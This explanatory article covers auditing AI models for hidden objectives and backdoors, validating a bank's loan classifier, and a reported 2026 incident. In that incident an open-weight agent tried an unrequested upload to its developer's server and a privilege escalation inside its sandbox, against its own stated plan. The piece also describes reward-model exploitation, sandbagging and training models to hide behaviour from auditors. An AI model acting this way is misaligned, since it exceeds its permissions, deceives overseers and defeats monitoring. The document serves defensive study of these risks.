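Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the scoring systems developers use in training, by exploiting their known flaws. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong because it had learned that reward models gave such recipes higher scores. Four teams then investigated the model.

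Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only send prompts and read answers, and it failed. This fits the general advantage of white-box access, but only one team had restricted access, so its skill or luck may also have mattered. The three successful teams had both weights and data, so it is hard to say how well they would have done with just the weights or just the data.

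A hidden objective isn't necessarily a backdoor. This model's objective could affect its answers to ordinary requests, such as one for a recipe, so the auditors could notice signs of it without knowing a trigger. If a model writes insecure code only when the prompt gives a certain year, its other answers contain no such signs. Searching the training data might work in both cases, if the behaviour came from the data and the auditor could recognise the relevant examples.

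*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the auditing format to models that deliberately underperform on tests. This behavior can be closer to a backdoor, since signs of being tested may work like a trigger.

Hidden behaviour is also harder to find if a developer has trained the model not to reveal it. *AuditBench* (2026), which evaluates auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours, includes instructions for rewriting answers that reveal a behaviour. The new answer must not refer to the behaviour even indirectly, must change the subject if necessary, and must read like a standard assistant's. The instructions also cover answers that must begin with a given phrase, which auditors often supply to get a model to disclose more.

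An auditor can't treat a denial, or a bland answer to a leading question, as good evidence that a model has no backdoor. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments showed that a confession isn't good evidence of a backdoor either.

AI agents have since carried out blind audits of backdoored models in Microsoft's November 2026 study of edited weights. If one model in 1,000 had such a backdoor, about 7% of GPT-6 Astra's alarms would be correct at the detection and false-positive rates in that study. That estimate is very uncertain because Astra raised only one false alarm on 103 clean checkpoints. Its true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 5%, so the share of correct alarms could be anywhere from about 1% to more than 70%.

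## Validating and monitoring a model in use

No detector is reliable enough to clear a model on its own, so a validator has to combine several imperfect checks. Which checks to use depends mostly on what the supplier provides. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that sending inputs and reading outputs is not enough for a serious audit. White-box access allows stronger searches for bad behaviour and closer study of how the model works. They also describe "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Because access limits what an audit can find, they want auditors to report what access they had.

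### What each level of access supports

The table applies this to the bank's loan classifier.

| The bank has | What it can check | What a clean result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Accuracy on past loans; suspected triggers, by editing applications | The classifier works on ordinary applications, and the edits tried don't activate a backdoor | Any trigger nobody tried |
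| Weights too | Small triggers, by inversion; distortions in the last layer; activations on live applications | There is probably no backdoor of the kinds these searches can find | Large triggers, and triggers made of several ordinary values |
| Weights and a reference model | Differences in weights, activations and decisions | The classifier has no large unexplained difference from the reference | Faults that both models share, and changes as small as normal variation |
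| Training data too | Wrong labels and unusual examples | The data contains no obvious poison | Correctly labelled poison, and later changes to the weights |

If the bank can use the model only through the supplier's online scoring service, the supplier can also replace the model after the bank has tested it. The bank could score the same 1,000 old applications every morning and compare the results with stored scores. A difference would show that something had changed, but identical scores would be weaker evidence that nothing had, because a newly added backdoor needn't affect applications without the trigger.

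With the model's weights, the bank can search for triggers directly, but a clean result is strong evidence only against the kinds of backdoor that the search is good at finding. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 5% chance of a backdoor, split evenly between triggers in a single field and triggers that combine several fields. Its search finds 80% of single-field triggers and 10% of combinations, with negligible false alarms. If it finds nothing, the chance of a single-field trigger falls from 2.5% to about 0.5%, but the chance of a combination falls only to about 2.3%. Running the same search again would add little, so the bank would need a method that is better at finding combinations.

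The bank can train a reference model itself. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend comparing a complex model with simpler ones, such as decision trees and linear models, to see whether the complexity improves accuracy enough to be worthwhile. This comparison can also show whether the bank needs the supplier. If the supplier's classifier is right about 67% of loans and the bank's own simple model about 66%, the bank accepts the risk of a hidden backdoor for about one more correct decision in every 100.

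If the bank has the training data, it can compare the labels against its own records. If an attacker changed "defaulted" to "repaid" on some loans, those labels would no longer match the payments the bank received. This check doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it misses poisoned examples whose labels are correct.

Sudjianto and Zhang also list several outlier tests. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a combination of values is:

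$$D^2=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Here $x$ is one application, $\mu$ is the average application, and $\Sigma$ records how much each value varies and how the values vary together. Suppose income and loan size have a correlation of 0.8. An applicant who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a $D^2$ of 2.5. An applicant with the same income who wants a loan 1.5 standard deviations below average has a $D^2$ of 22.5, far above the usual 5% threshold of about 6. A check of each column's range would flag neither applicant.

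This test could therefore catch a trigger made of ordinary values that seldom occur together, though it would miss one that used a common combination. It would also flag innocent applications, such as one from a well-paid person who wants a small loan.

### The three parts of bank validation

Sudjianto and Zhang divide model validation into conceptual soundness, outcome analysis and ongoing monitoring. They mainly address ordinary faults, but some of their advice would also make a backdoor harder to hide.

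A review of conceptual soundness includes checking whether there is a good reason for each input to be in the model. Sudjianto and Zhang give the example of a customer's location, which may be correlated with default but have no causal effect once the model takes income and credit history into account. The bank would then have a reason to leave out the address, and it has even less reason to include the applicant's name. Leaving them out would also remove two fields whose spelling could carry a trigger.

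They also suggest sorting continuous values into bands. If the bank rounds every requested amount to the nearest \$1,000 before it reaches the classifier, a trigger in the last three digits can't work, even if no one knows about it. Rounding is simpler than averaging the scores of many altered applications, but it protects only the fields the bank rounds.

With few enough bands, the bank could score every possible application, even with black-box access. Five inputs with ten bands each allow only 100,000 applications. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof that a black-box search can fail doesn't apply here, because it depends on there being far too many inputs to try.

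The bank would still have to decide which approvals were wrong. Sudjianto and Zhang favour inputs with a monotonic effect, such as income, where an increase can only help the applicant. If the full list showed an approval in the lowest income band and a rejection in the next one up, with everything else the same, the bank would have reason to investigate. Wide bands also discard information, and the bank can use past loans to measure how much accuracy is lost.

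For outcome analysis, validators should prepare the test data in the same way that the live system prepares applications. Validators often standardise formats and fill in missing values before testing. If the live system doesn't, this may remove an odd spelling or a blank field that would have activated the backdoor. The bank should also closely examine past applications that the supplier's classifier approved but the bank's own simple model rejected, because any approvals caused by the backdoor are likely to be among them.

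The same comparison also helps with ongoing monitoring, particularly if the bank groups applications by who submitted them. Suppose the two models normally disagree in this way on 5% of applications. An adviser with 40 clients should have about two such cases, and fewer than one adviser in two million would have 12 or more by chance. An adviser with that many might still have unusual clients, so the next step would be to edit the clients' applications and see what changes the decision.

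After every update, the bank also needs to repeat its checks, including the hash check and the comparison with the previous weights. RAND counts the disruption of replacing and rechecking a compromised model among the harms of an attack. A bank that keeps its own simple model ready can use that model while it investigates.

### What current rules ask for

The US guidance of April 2026, the successor to SR 11-7, includes principles of independent challenge and vendor oversight that give a validator good grounds to ask a supplier for weights or training data. These principles don't require validators to search for backdoors, and US supervisory guidance doesn't have the force of law.

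The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing backdoors. It treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless they are used to detect fraud. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient to attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, they must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data (data poisoning) or of pre-trained components (model poisoning). A supplier could hardly meet this duty without considering backdoors, but the article doesn't specify which test to use or how thorough a search must be. It also focuses on unauthorised third parties, whereas in the loan example the supplier itself is dishonest.

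The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. A lender in the EU therefore needs to confirm which date now applies to its system.

NIST published its latest taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in March 2025. It describes backdoor poisoning and several defences, including cleaning the training data, reconstructing triggers and inspecting models. The taxonomy gives validators and suppliers a common vocabulary, which could help them write a contract, but it doesn't require anyone to use these defences.

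### The Qwen incident

In October 2026, a security test led to public suspicion of a backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba had released in August. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports more than three million downloads of the model from Hugging Face.

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells its own AI models, tested Qwen as an agent on a Microsoft benchmark of security analysts' work. The task was to write a rule that detects when someone downloads a malicious file with the tool curl and then runs it. Franzen (2026) reports in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the model first inspected the machine's temporary files, file-transfer tools and network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. The upload didn't include anything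 the model had learned about the machine.

The attempt failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection. The company published its account on 26 October as *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. It emphasised that just before the attempted upload, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

People understandably suspected a backdoor, because the model had done something harmful that nobody asked for, contrary to its stated plan, and the destination belonged to its own developer. Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and when it reran the same prompt, the model wrote a correct detection rule. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) gives Cohere's estimate that a service with 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 such attempts. If the rate came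 from a single event, it would be very uncertain, and the weekly figure could plausibly be more than five times higher.

Cohere then looked for what had prompted the upload. Hundreds of times, it gave the model the beginning of the model's own command and let the model write the rest. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 23% to 36% of these completions contacted an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to steal credentials. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share containing an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%.

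Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the original upload was deliberate or left over from training. Alibaba offered no explanation in the first days. AsiaOne reported that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment, and KIberblick wrote on 27 October that the company had not answered questions from two technology news sites.

### Objections to Cohere's evidence

Many researchers thought a training artefact was more likely. AI companies train agents in simulated computer systems, and KIberblick explains that a model trained on Alibaba's systems might have learned to save files in Alibaba's storage and might occasionally still do so when running elsewhere. Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang said the company's own models had also picked up strange habits in training, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026).

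Some security specialists suggested that the model was trying out a harmless transfer to see what its rule should detect. Franzen objects that the rule was supposed to catch someone downloading and running a file, while the model tried to upload one.

Critics also said Cohere had steered the model by starting the commands for it. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without such help. It released a record of that attempt and a script for repeating the completions. But the record stops before the result of the upload, and the script generates commands without running them. The generated addresses included placeholders and some addresses belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Cohere hadn't published the same test on other companies' models, so nobody could say whether Qwen was unusual.

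When Franzen's publication, VentureBeat, checked the Beijing storage address, Alibaba Cloud replied that it didn't exist. That makes a working collection point less likely, but it doesn't show whether the address existed on the day of the test. Cohere's commercial interest in the outcome is a reason to want independent tests, though it doesn't make the recorded command any less real. Cohere competes with Qwen and sells to governments that may be wary of Chinese models.

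### Check Point's 64 replays

The security company Check Point published a further test on 29 October in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Its researchers cut off the recorded command just before the destination and had the model complete it 64 times. The model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid and some apparently on a local network. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) describes the results.

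The 64 attempts produced 52 different destinations, so no single destination can have appeared more than 13 times. If the recorded text had activated a backdoor with a fixed address, that address should have appeared in nearly every replay. The result is therefore good evidence against this kind of backdoor, but weaker evidence against one that uses many addresses or one whose trigger was missing from the replayed text.

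Check Point also started some replays earlier in the record and found that swapping the order of two file-transfer tools in a list changed how often the model later wrote a network command with curl. Such a trivial change shouldn't matter to a model carrying out a deliberate plan, although it could affect a poorly made backdoor.

The replays don't measure how often the model would start an upload unprompted. For that, the whole chain matters:

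$$P(\text{upload})=P(\text{starts a transfer})\times P(\text{outside destination}\mid\text{starts a transfer})$$

Cohere's completions and Check Point's replays both begin after the model has started to use a tool, so they can only be used to estimate how often it chooses an outside destination, not how often it starts an unrequested transfer. If the model chose an outside destination in 23% of transfers but started an unrequested transfer once in a million calls, uploads would occur about once in 4.3 million calls. If it attempted an unrequested transfer once in 100,000 calls, researchers would need around 300,000 fresh calls for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt.

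### Why the cause is hard to establish

An investigator trying to tell malice from error has to ask how much more likely the evidence would be under one explanation than under the other. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{planted}\mid E)}{P(\text{accident}\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid\text{planted})}{P(E\mid\text{accident})}\times\frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{accident})}$$

Here $E$ is a piece of evidence, such as the Alibaba address. Suppose a backdoor planted by Alibaba would use such an address 90% of the time, and an accidental habit learned on Alibaba's systems would do so 60% of the time. The address then multiplies the odds of a planted backdoor by only 1.5. If an investigator started with odds of one in 100, they would still be less than one in 60.

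The normal result from the same prompt is evidence against a backdoor. If the prompt had contained a trigger that worked 95% of the time, the second run would have had only a 1 in 20 chance of going normally. But the trigger might have been something the model wrote during the first run, such as a particular sequence of commands, which repeating the prompt wouldn't necessarily reproduce. An attacker might also accept a backdoor that rarely works.

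The mismatch between the model's reasoning and its action is equally hard to interpret. It could be a sign of concealment, but KIberblick cites a report that the same reasoning also referred to an earlier conversation that never took place. Simple confusion could have produced both errors.

The techniques described earlier could narrow the possibilities, since anyone can inspect Qwen's weights. A trigger scanner might find a phrase that reliably causes uploads, which would strengthen the case for a planted backdoor. Comparing the file with Alibaba's official release would reveal tampering by somebody else, but it couldn't rule out a backdoor planted by Alibaba. The training data would be more useful. Thousands of routine tasks that saved files in Alibaba's storage would support an accidental cause, while a small group of examples linking an odd phrase to uploads would support a deliberate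 one. Only Alibaba has that data, and even a complete record might not show why somebody included a particular example.

Bot Mutiny reports that one early sceptic who examined Cohere's records found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Wes reaches a similar view and recommends withholding broad autonomous powers from the model until someone has investigated further. That seems right, because a company can restrict a model for attempting an unsafe action without having the much stronger evidence needed to accuse its developer of sabotage.

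### Limiting the damage without finding the backdoor

Cohere's test environment blocked the upload without identifying its cause. The main advantage of containment is that it limits what a model can do whether its behaviour is malicious or mistaken.

The simplest safeguard is to limit an agent's permissions. An agent that writes detection rules may need to read log files, but not to send data to arbitrary internet addresses. Wes suggests choosing one agent that should work offline, checking its actual access, removing any ability to upload, and confirming that it can still do its job. KIberblick recommends blocking all outgoing traffic by default and allowing only the destinations a task requires. On cloud servers, it also recommends blocking the address that supplies temporary access keys, so that an agent can't use the server's permissions.

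A sandbox isolates the commands an agent runs from the rest of an organisation's systems, and it has to withstand the agent's attempts to get around it. In another of Cohere's tests, the container blocked Qwen from creating a temporary disk in memory, and Qwen then tried to gain administrator privileges inside a separate part of the system. KIberblick advises switching off the Linux feature Qwen used.

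Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends human approval for actions that could do serious harm, such as running commands or changing permissions. The organisation has to choose these actions carefully, because a reviewer who gets too many requests may start approving them without reading. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to read properly, reviewing them takes an hour and 40 minutes. Requests also need to show the exact command, because the agent's own description of it may be wrong, and Cohere says a reasoning trace is not a security boundary.

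Containment is much less effective when the harm is in the output the model is supposed to produce. A coding model needs no unusual permissions to insert security flaws, and the flaws can leave the sandbox in code the organisation wanted. A human reviewer may miss them, so the organisation still has to test the code.

The loan classifier raises the same problem, because approving loans is its job, but the bank can still limit what an approval does. It could allow automatic approval only for loans below \$20,000, and send an application to a loan officer whenever the classifier approves it but the bank's own simple model rejects it. If the models disagreed in this way on 5% of 10,000 applications a month, officers would review those 500. Most of the company's clients with weak applications would probably be among them, and an officer could reject them on their merits without knowing that a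 backdoor existed. Clients with borderline applications might still get through.

Good logs make later investigation easier. KIberblick points out that Cohere noticed the upload only because it had recorded blocked actions as well as successful ones. A log should contain the full input, the exact version of the model, its settings and every command the model issued, so that investigators can replay events from the beginning. The bank should also store each application as it arrived, before any rounding. If it later discovers that a certain ending guarantees approval, it can search its records for every loan the backdoor may have affected.

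### TrojAI's advice to organisations

In their final report on TrojAI, Reese and colleagues advise organisations to set up a dedicated team to attack their own AI models, or to use a certification body, before deploying them in critical systems. They say no single safeguard is enough, and recommend a combination that includes careful sourcing of data, checks on where a model came from, filtering of inputs and outputs while it runs, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring for unusual behaviour. They also want organisations that use AI in critical roles to invest in research on better defences.

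The programme tested detectors and repairs much more thoroughly than it tested this combination, so its results don't show how much protection each additional safeguard gives. The reason to use several is that they fail in different circumstances. Rounding the requested amount stops a trigger in the last digits even if trigger inversion missed it, and a loan officer may reject a bad application whose trigger was in another field. Two safeguards with the same weakness would add much less protection. For example, if the bank's simple model learned from the same poisoned data as the supplier's classifier, both might approve the same bad loans.

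Reese and colleagues are more pessimistic about large language models, for which they consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. That is too sweeping, because newer scanners have recovered fixed triggers, though they remain weak against triggers based on meaning or context. An organisation that gives a language model access to its files and systems therefore has more reason to rely on containment than a bank that may be able to test its small loan classifier on every possible input.
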